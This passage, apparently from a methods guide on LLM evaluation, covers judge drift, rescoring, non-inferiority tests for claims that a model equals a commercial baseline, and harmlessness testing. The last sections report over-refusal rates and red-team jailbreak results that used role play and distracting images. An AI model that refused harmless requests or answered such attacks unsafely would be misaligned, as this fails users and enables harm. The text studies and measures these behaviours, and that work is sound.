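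With five qualities and a 10% risk, the threshold is 10 / 0.1 = 100. Suppose q is 0.50, the stake is 0.8, and the judge becomes more lenient, so g is now 0.60. Each anchor multiplies the bet by 1 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 1.08. After 60 anchors the bet reaches 1.08⁶⁰, or about 101, and the alarm goes off.

If the judge has not changed, g equals q on average, so the bets neither gain nor lose on average. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With ten such bets, the chance that at least one reaches 100 is at most 10%, however often the researchers check.

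An ordinary statistical test doesn't offer this protection, because every repeat is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments on ratings of assistant answers, repeated z-tests, which compare recent averages with the original one, gave false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. The betting method did so on 3%. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the z-tests gave false alarms on 67% of unchanged streams. A group that checks its judge only once, before submission, can use an ordinary test.

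Li simulated a silent update by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through each run. The replacement raised average scores by no more than about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Detection was also slow, typically coming about 500 answers after the change.

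A stricter judge is harder to handle, because it also lowers the baseline's score and can set off an alarm about the baseline first. Li's rule therefore attributes the change to the judge if the anchors set off an alarm before the baseline does or within 300 answers afterwards. When Li made the judge stricter by rewriting its prompt, the rule identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in all 120 on the summaries. If the baseline changes at the same time, the rule still attributes the change only to the judge, so the group has to rescore before it can draw any conclusion about the baseline.

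Li's bets follow averages, so they could miss a change like Gemma's, in which stricter scores for weak answers largely cancelled out more lenient scores for strong ones. Checking weak and strong anchors separately would help. People may also need to relabel the anchors after some years, if their idea of a good answer has changed.

### When an apparent gain of 0.4 becomes a loss of 0.1

Suppose a group's baseline scored 7.2 with an old version of the judge, and its new model scores 7.6 with the new version. The group also had both versions of the judge score the same anchors, and the anchors' average score rose from 6.8 to 7.3. The change in the judge could therefore account for the whole 0.4-point difference between the models.

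The new version of the judge is apparently 0.5 points more lenient, so it would give the baseline about 7.2 + 0.5 = 7.7. The new model scored 7.6, so its apparent gain of 0.4 becomes a loss of 0.1.

This correction assumes that the new judge shifted every score by the same amount. If the new judge behaves as Gemma 4 did, it may have raised the scores of strong answers more than those of weak ones. Suppose the anchors with scores near 7 rose by 0.9 and the weaker ones by much less. The baseline would then score about 8.1, and the new model would be 0.5 worse. If the anchors near 7 had risen by only 0.1, the new model would be 0.3 better.

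The estimated shift is also uncertain. If the group has 48 anchors and the changes in their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin of error on the average shift is about 0.3. The difference between the models could then be from −0.4 to +0.2, before allowing for uncertainty in the models' own scores. The group should report that it found no improvement, but not claim that its model is worse.

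### Rescoring both models with one judge

If the group still has the baseline's answers, it can have the new judge score them and compare the result directly with 7.6, without this correction. Rescoring handles changes in both origin and order, and it works even when the baseline model is no longer available. The judges that Lushtaku and colleagues tested cost between $0.25 and $4.16 per 1,000 judgments, so rescoring 400 answers from each of two models would cost at most about $3.50. Correction with anchors is mainly useful when only an old average survives, which is more common when researchers link scores across years.

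A group that expects to change judges can prepare in four steps:

1. Keep every answer from both models, together with the prompts, the judge's instructions and its complete output.
2. Score both models' answers with the same judge version and the same instructions. For pairwise comparisons, show each pair in both orders.
3. Before any switch, have the old and new judges score the anchors several times, and check resolution, order and origin. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that were working properly, provided they included both clearly good and clearly bad answers.
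4. If the new judge passes the resolution check, rescore all the saved answers from both models. Report the old scores separately.

The third step has a deadline when the old judge is a closed model. A group that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge in early December 2026 has less than six weeks to score its anchors with that model. After that, the group can still rescore its saved answers with another judge, but it can't measure how the two judges differ on material that GPT-4.1 never scored.

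Repeated scoring matters because judges vary even at temperature zero. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), one judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at that setting. The paper also recommends that comparisons between vendors use a judge from a different family than the models under test, because judges tend to favour their own family's answers. A group comparing its Qwen-based model with a Claude baseline should therefore choose a judge from neither family.

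Using one judge for both models doesn't remove every bias. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a judge may make different mistakes on different systems. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those answers. It also wrongly flags 2% of the first model's harmless answers and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second model discusses the danger at length before declining. The measured rates will be 10.8% and 16.2%, although the models are equally safe. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model separately.

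### Open and closed judges

A group can keep using an open-weight judge after its developer retires it, because the group can keep the weights. The updates that Zhang and Yang studied were all to open-weight models, so open weights don't make new versions compatible with old ones, but they do let researchers keep using the old version.

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on safety training, chose the open-weight Llama-3-70B as its judge because GPT-4 was expensive and "subject to change". Both models agreed with human labels on more than 90% of 300 test cases. OpenAI later scheduled that version of GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so a benchmark that relied on it would have needed a new judge.

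*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) excluded all closed judges, mainly because nobody could repeat the measurements later. The method also needed the probabilities of all ten digits the judge might give as a score, and commercial services provide only some of these. Another reason was to allow a check of whether the judge had already seen the test data.

The case for closed judges is that the best of them are more accurate on some tasks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges in spring 2026. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

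κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when a judge agrees with the labels no more often than chance, and 1 when it agrees perfectly. MT-Bench contains people's preferences between answers, while JudgeBench contains harder pairs of answers, many from mathematics and programming, in which one answer is objectively correct.

| Judge | Access | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
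|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open-weight | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 0.461 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.457 | 0.606 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 0.451 | 0.309 |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open-weight | 0.441 | 0.687 |

On preferences, open and closed judges performed similarly. On the harder pairs, the two best closed judges clearly led, but the open models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-oss did better than GPT-5.4 and far better than GPT-4o, which many published studies have used as a judge.

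Lushtaku and colleagues found something similar for everyday preferences after tuning their judges' instructions. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash both had a kappa of 0.17, and Gemma cost about half as much. These values are low partly because the task is subjective. The researchers reached a kappa of only about 0.2 when they labelled 200 examples themselves. They compared Gemma only with small, cheap closed models, so the result doesn't show that Gemma matches the best closed models.

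Switching to an open judge can also change how models rank. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) used a closed Gemini judge and an open-weight Qwen judge to grade the same explanations of videos. Gemini accepted 36.8% of them and Qwen accepted 62.0%. Eight of the nine systems moved by no more than two places between judges, but the other rose from ninth with Gemini to fourth with Qwen. Qwen tended to give longer answers higher scores, while Gemini tended to give them lower ones. A group whose new model writes longer answers than the baseline could therefore reach a different conclusion with each judge.

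Most alignment studies do better with an open judge for the main result and a closed judge from another model family as a check. If the two agree about which model is better, readers can have more confidence in the result. Readers can also still repeat the open judge's scoring after the provider withdraws the closed judge. If the judges disagree, human raters should label a sample of the answers to find out which judge is more accurate on that material. Where the open judge is clearly worse, as it may be for difficult technical answers, researchers should use the closed judge for the main result and publish the open judge's scores beside it.

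The group should run the open judge on its own machines if it can, because monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues suggests that commercial hosts change open-weight models too. Lushtaku and colleagues ran most of the judges in their comparison through OpenRouter, so even their open-weight results depended on outside services. They also warn that scores from different versions of their software probably won't be comparable, so the record has to include the software version as well as the weights. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for judge models, covers the judge's version, settings and date of access and, if the judge is closed, whether the researchers offer an open alternative.

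A frozen judge can become less accurate as the models it grades change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most judges trained on current models' answers had difficulty judging answers from newer models, while older models' answers were relatively easy to judge. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. A group that keeps one judge for several years should therefore have people label a small sample of answers from each new model. If the judge agrees with those labels less often than before, the group can choose a better judge and rescore the saved answers from every model in the comparison.

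## Testing a claim of equal helpfulness

The parity claim "Our model is as helpful as Claude Opus 4.7" is too vague to test. Besides recording the exact version, settings and date, the university group has to say which requests the claim covers, because a model that matches Claude at writing letters may be much worse at programming. It also has to name the judge and set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as equal helpfulness. With a margin of 5 points, the claim might read: "On harmless requests sampled from our university's chat service, our model's win rate against claude-opus-4-7 is above 45%, according to this judge."

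### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Finding no statistically significant difference between two models does not show that they are equally good, though researchers often conclude that it does. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that the same result would be expected from a study too small to detect a real difference.

Suppose the group's model has 40 wins, 10 ties and 50 losses on 100 requests. Its win rate is 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 54%. The interval includes 50%, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes 36%, which would mean losing nearly two comparisons out of three. Fewer requests would make the interval wider, so collecting less data can make a finding of "no significant difference" more likely.

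Non-inferiority testing starts from the opposite assumption. Let d be the new model's win rate minus 50%, and Δ the margin. The null hypothesis, in the form that *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives for two models on the same data, is that the new model is unacceptably worse:

H₀: d ≤ −Δ, against H₁: d > −Δ

The group can claim parity only if its data reject H₀. To test this, it calculates the 95% interval for the win rate and checks whether the lower end is above 50% minus the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. A claim of equivalence is stricter because the whole interval has to lie within the margin on both sides of 50%.

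| Requests | Win rate | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Shortfall shown to be under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 36% to 54% | No | No |
| 800 | 50% | 47% to 53% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 48% | 47% to 49% | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the new model is almost certainly a little worse, but by less than the group said would matter. This happens in real studies too. *NOLLI* (2026), which used a set of English and Korean puzzles, found statistically detectable differences between the two languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, well within the study's margin of 10.

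### How many prompts, and what margin

If two models are equally good and there are no ties, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√n for n prompts. With 80 prompts it is 5.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way.

To have an 80% chance of showing that an equally good model falls short by less than Δ, a study needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / Δ²

prompts. For a margin of 5 points, that is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 784. A margin of 10 points needs only 196 prompts, but a margin of 2 points needs 4,900. Ties reduce the number, because they make the score vary less. If the judge calls 30% of comparisons ties, about 550 prompts are enough for the 5-point margin. But if the new model is really 2 points worse than the baseline, only 3 points of the margin are left, and the study needs about 2,200 prompts without ties.

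The right margin depends on what users get in return for a slightly worse model. A group whose model is much cheaper than Claude, or can run on a hospital's own computers, could justify a wider margin than one whose model has neither advantage. Medical researchers face the same choice. CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, used a margin of 8 percentage points. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which cites the trial to put its own margin in context, gives the trial's result as a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9.

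The group has to choose the margin before it sees the data, because afterwards anyone can find a margin that the results meet. *PRISM* (2026) reports an analysis with a margin of 7 points, which a reviewer suggested after the researchers had seen their main results. The paper labels this analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently shown a difference of 7 points to be negligible. A group without an agreed margin can report the tightest one that its data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, and let readers decide whether it is tight enough. In the example with 100 requests, that margin would be about 14 points.

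A noisy judge can make a worse model look equal, and using more prompts doesn't fix this. If a careful judge would prefer the new model 40% of the time, but the actual judge picks at random on half the prompts, the measured win rate will be 45%. Random picks move every win rate towards 50%, which makes parity easier to show and superiority harder. The group can check for this by including a model that it knows is clearly worse, such as its own model before training. If the judge also rates that model equal to Claude, the test can't support a claim of parity.

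### Parity claims from 2023

The Vicuna Team (2023) based its claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality on scores from GPT-4. The team had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories. GPT-4 then rated the two chatbots' answers to each question together, giving each a score out of 10. Vicuna got 638 points in total, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

This result overstates how close the models were to parity. Vicuna's base model, LLaMA-13B, got 74% of Vicuna's points even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704, depending on which model's answers GPT-4 was comparing with Vicuna's.

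More usefully, the same post reports that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. Even if none of these were ties, the win rate would be 45%, with an interval from 34% to 56%. That range includes both equal performance, at 50%, and a win rate 15 points lower. The team didn't say which version of ChatGPT it had used, but it called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Other researchers soon reused the questions. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a way to fine-tune models with less memory, also used them to score models relative to ChatGPT, but added human raters because nobody had yet shown that GPT-4's ratings matched people's.

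In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of commercial models. They judged its answers equal or preferable to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58% and text-davinci-003's in 65%.

"Equal or preferable" counts each tie as a full success, while a win rate counts it as half. If two equally good models tie on 30% of prompts, each is "equal or preferable" on 65%. LIMA's 65% against text-davinci-003 could therefore mean that it was better or just as good, depending on the number of ties. Against GPT-4, LIMA's win rate can't have been higher than its "equal or preferable" rate of 43%, which is significantly below 50% with 300 prompts.

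Zhou and colleagues didn't claim parity with GPT-4, and said that people typically preferred GPT-4, Claude and Bard to their model, LIMA. Their main claim was that a model learns almost everything in pre-training, and that a few good examples are enough to teach it the right style. LIMA also beat a model trained from the same starting weights on 52,000 examples, which is better evidence for that claim than the comparisons with commercial models. The test prompts may also have favoured LIMA. Some of the researchers wrote 230 of them while others wrote training examples, and the paper acknowledges "significant contact" between the two groups.

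Meta used a much stronger design for Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) compared the 70-billion-parameter version with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a dated snapshot, on 1,917 single prompts and 2,256 longer conversations. Three people rated each pair of answers. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons and tied 31.5%, for a win rate of 51.8% when ties count as half a win. If each prompt counts as one independent comparison, the confidence interval is about 1.2 points either way, so the result would have satisfied even a 2-point margin.

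That interval covers only random variation in which prompts Meta chose. Meta had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat. When Meta repeated the evaluation without a system prompt for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, a change several times larger than the sampling error. The prompts also included no coding or reasoning tasks, and Meta asked raters which answer was better in the sense of "helpful while also being safe and honest", which mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. The evidence supports parity with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with this system prompt, on everyday requests. OpenAI had already released a June version when the paper appeared in July.

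Meta's next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), relied on weaker reasoning. It compared the largest Llama 3 with a date-stamped version of GPT-4, found win rates "within the margin of error" on nearly all capabilities, and concluded that the model was "very competitive" with the industry's best. The report set no non-inferiority margin, so the comparison shows only that those differences were not statistically significant.

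### How imitation models won over raters

Vicuna was an imitation model, meaning an open model trained on a commercial model's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models were as good as the originals. They trained their own imitations of ChatGPT on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

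The researchers were surprised at first by how good the answers looked. Then they gave the models tests with known correct answers. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Before imitation | After imitating a broad mix of conversations | After imitating answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

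ChatGPT scored 31%. Broad imitation had made the models less accurate, and it didn't improve their results on tests of programming or general knowledge. Training on factual questions helped, but only with that kind of question.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before imitation training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organised answer. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends, so using it as the judge instead of people would not have exposed the problem.

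A larger sample would not have exposed it either. With 70% of answers rated equal or better, the model would have had a good chance of passing a non-inferiority test, which would have correctly shown that these raters liked its answers about as much as ChatGPT's. But the raters were judging mostly what they could see. The researchers had left out programming prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. A claim of equal helpfulness therefore needs a second test on tasks with checkable answers, or raters who know the subject well enough to notice mistakes.

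### DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Developers of open-weight models still make such claims. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that its largest model "outperforms" Claude Opus 4.6 at Chinese office work. DeepSeek prepared 30 tasks from 13 industries and ran both models at maximum reasoning effort in its own agent software. Annotators compared the results without knowing which model had produced them. DeepSeek's model had a "non-loss rate" of 63%, meaning it won or tied on about 19 of the 30 tasks.

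This design improves on Vicuna's because it names the baseline exactly, uses tasks that resemble real work, and has people do the judging. But "non-loss" again counts ties as successes, so the figure alone is compatible with a win rate anywhere from 32% to 63%. If none of the 19 were ties, the interval would be about 46% to 81%, which would just satisfy a 5-point margin. If five were ties, it would be 39% to 71% and fall short of that margin. Neither interval excludes 50%, so the result doesn't establish that DeepSeek's model is better.

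Other results in the same report depend on equally small numbers or on the choice of prompts. On 30 internal programming tasks, DeepSeek's model solved 67% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70%, a difference of one task. In everyday Chinese writing, DeepSeek's model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1%. On the hardest creative writing prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 beat DeepSeek's model by 52.0% to 45.9%.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its own evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in May 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on a mathematics competition (97% against 92%), but worse on a private test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%) and a private programming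 test (44% against 60%).

CAISI is an American agency and may not be a neutral judge of a Chinese model, but it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. Its results are a reason not to extend the claim about Chinese office work to other tasks, but they don't refute that claim, because the tests measure capability.

The table compares the designs. Its last column shows the smallest shortfall that a study of each size had an 80% chance of ruling out, assuming the models were equally good and there were no ties.

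| Model | Baseline | Prompts | Judge | Shortfall it could rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | ChatGPT, version not given | 80 | GPT-4 | 16 points |
| LIMA | GPT-4 and others, April 2023 | 300 | Crowd workers | 8 points |
| Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models | ChatGPT | 255 | Crowd workers | 9 points |
| Llama 2-Chat | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 4,173 | Three raters per prompt | 2 points |
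| DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 30 | Blind annotators | 26 points |

### When the baseline is updated

A well-tested parity claim can still become out of date. The Bradley-Terry model estimates by how much. It gives each model i a strength sᵢ, and the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

The odds of a win (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) then equal exp(sᵢ − sⱼ). One can compare two models through a third by multiplying or dividing odds.

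Suppose the group's model has a win rate of 50% against the old version of X, so its odds are 1. The provider then releases an update that beats the old version 60% of the time, which is odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The group's model hasn't changed, but its odds against the new version are 1 / 1.5, which is a win rate of 40%, or 10 points below parity.

Versions do sometimes differ by this much, and the newer one isn't always stronger. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) lists win rates of 22.1% for GPT-4's March 2023 version and 15.8% for its June version, both against the November 2023 preview. The odds are 0.284 and 0.188, so the March version should beat the June version about 60% of the time. The June version's shorter answers may be part of the reason.

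These conversions are only estimates. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that strength is a single number, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which judge models' preferences broke this rule. To claim parity with the new version of X, the group has to run the comparison again.

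### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard changed their baselines

Published win rates often come from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and both have changed their baselines. AlpacaEval 2.0 replaced text-davinci-003 with the November 2023 preview of GPT-4, which is the baseline named on a copy of the leaderboard in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024). A model as good as the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would have a win rate of 50% against that version, but about 22% on this leaderboard.

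AlpacaEval also introduced a correction for length, because its judge favoured long answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It adds two terms to the difference in strength in the Bradley-Terry model:

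log-odds of a win = (difference in strength) + (effect of length) + (effect of the particular request)

The length correction fits a formula to the judge's past preferences, sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same instructions. The March version of GPT-4 rose from 22.1% to 35.3%. An "AlpacaEval win rate" can therefore be a score against text-davinci-003, a raw score against the GPT-4 preview or a length-corrected one, and these aren't directly comparable.

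Arena-Hard's first version compared models with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 500 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 71.4%. On the second version, Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 54.2%. The lower score doesn't show that Claude got worse, because the prompts and judge changed between versions. The baseline seems to have changed too, from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o3-mini, which scores exactly 50 on the second list. Researchers also choose their own baselines. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) ran Arena-Hard against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its win rates can't be compared directly with those on either list.

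Scores against a shared baseline are an inefficient way to test whether two models are equally helpful, because a prompt on which both lose to the baseline doesn't show which is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 baselines on Arena-Hard's second version and found that the strongest, OpenAI's o3, was the worst choice. It beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and only 45% of prompts produced different verdicts for an average pair of models.

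Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a 55% to 45% preference between two models takes 617 prompts on which the models get different verdicts. This figure comes from the earlier formula, with a 5% risk of error instead of 2.5%. With o3 as the baseline, a study would need about 1,372 prompts to get 617 such prompts, and the benchmark contains only a little over half that total. They therefore recommend direct comparison when a study has a natural baseline or no more than three models. A parity claim already has a baseline, so the group should compare its model directly with that baseline.

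## Testing a claim of equal harmlessness

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, but one refuses 2% of harmless requests and the other refuses 25%. A study that reports only the rate of harmful answers would present the models as equally harmless and leave out the difference in refusals. A claim of equal harmlessness therefore needs comparisons on both harmful and harmless requests.

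### Two rates that hardly predict each other

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and attack success for 21 open-weight models. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032), so a model's over-refusal rate gives almost no information about how often it helps with harmful requests. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, which contains many harmless prompts that look dangerous:

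| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can avoid over-refusing without giving more harmful answers.

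The two judge models in the study agreed closely about over-refusals but much less about harmful answers. If people can check only some of the judge's verdicts, they should check the ones on harmful requests.

A claim of parity requires the new model to pass on both rates, each with its own non-inferiority margin. If the baseline gives harmful answers to 3% of requests, a 5-point margin would allow a model that does so almost three times as often. A 2-point margin is more sensible, but the test would need about 1,140 harmful prompts to give a model equal to the baseline an 80% chance of passing. If that model also has an 80% chance of passing the test on harmless requests, its chance of passing both is only about 64%.

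### Eight models and 726 fixed prompts

The choice of baseline can also decide whether a claim of equal harmlessness succeeds. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors. Professional red-teamers had written the prompts to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, using general techniques such as role play and distracting text. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. People who did not know which model had written each answer gave 82,256 ratings, on a scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful".

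The paper gives two sets of attack success rates, which disagree about the older models:

| Model | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4–7% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 26–27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | under 3% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–20% | 19% |

The appendix is probably right. Ford and colleagues report that attack success rose by 8 points between the GPT models and by 10 points between the Claude models, which matches the appendix exactly. The rates in the main text would imply rises of about 21 and at least 16 points. The individual ratings also support the appendix, because 19.2% of those for GPT-4o and 10.7% of those for Claude Sonnet 3.5 were "mildly harmful" or worse. An earlier report on the four older models, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), puts the two rates at 19% and about 11%.

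Suppose the university group's model gives harmful answers to 15% of the same prompts. By the main text's figures, it would be more harmful than both older models and less harmful than both newer ones. By the appendix's figures, it would be more harmful than Claude Sonnet 3.5 but less harmful than the other three. Its 4-point leads over GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be about as large as chance could produce, because each model gave only 726 answers, however many people rated them. But the group could still turn a clear failure into an apparent success just by replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with its successor as the baseline.

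GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are new models with new names, so these results are not evidence of silent updates. They do show that a newer commercial model can be an easier standard to meet, though it can also be a harder one, as happened with the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 on sensitive questions. If such a change happened behind an alias, readers could not tell from the name that the model had changed.

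A change of raters may explain part of the rise. Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and 12 rated the newer models'. One of the paper's analyses includes 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both. Raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and an attack counted as successful if the answer was rated at least mildly harmful. If the later raters were stricter about borderline answers, the newer models would look more harmful than they were.

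Stricter raters can't easily explain the whole pattern, because attack success fell in the other two pairs, from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers could have measured any change in strictness by asking the later raters to score a few hundred of the older answers.

A test of parity has to cover both adversarial and harmless prompts. The study used only adversarial ones, so it doesn't show whether the newer models also refuse fewer harmless requests.

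### Where to draw the line for harm

GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o if "mildly harmful" answers count as successful attacks, but better if only more serious harm counts. The table shows percentages of all ratings, calculated from the counts Ford and colleagues published. A default refusal is a generic answer such as "I can't help with that".

| Model | Default refusal | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Very or extremely harmful |
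|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 10.7% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 8.2% | 4.4% |

The newer Claude model has the higher rate at every threshold, although the gap shrinks as the harm gets more serious. A group should therefore choose its threshold before seeing the results and report the full distribution.

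Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but the refusal figures also cast doubt on this explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave far fewer default refusals than GPT-4o and still had a lower harm score. It may have refused in longer, less generic ways that the raters didn't label as default refusals.

### What a refusal count means after safe completions

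GPT-5 gives almost no default refusals, probably because OpenAI changed how it trains its models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025.

Earlier models learned to judge the user's intent from the request, and then either to comply fully or to refuse. This made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks, but refused when the same question sounded slightly more suspicious. The new training judges the answer instead. The model can answer directly, give only general information that stays within the safety rules, or decline and suggest an alternative. During training, each answer earns the reward

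r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. As an illustration, a detailed but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 would earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as the rules allow.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that safe-completion training works. Its researchers trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful on 53% of prompts and the refusal version more helpful on 30%. The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less serious. On requests related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused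 moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. Ford and colleagues' ratings show a similar shift from severe to mild harm between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although their study didn't test the cause.

For a model trained this way, refusals are a poor measure of safety, so a judge has to read what each answer contains. Some automatic scoring programs look for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count every other answer as harmful. Because only 0.4% of GPT-5's answers were default refusals, such a program would report an attack success rate of 99.6%, whereas human raters put it at about 27%. Most of the answers that only the program would count as harmful engaged with the request without causing harm.

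Counting refusals also misses some of the ways a model can fail legitimate users. If a chemistry student asks for a calculation and gets general safety advice, the model hasn't refused, but the student still lacks the answer. On the four-point helpfulness scale used by Yuan and colleagues, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, a partial answer 3 and a complete answer 4. A study of harmless requests should report how many got a complete answer, a partial answer and a refusal. Otherwise a model that often withholds details could appear to have no over-refusal problem.

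### Filters and routing inside the score

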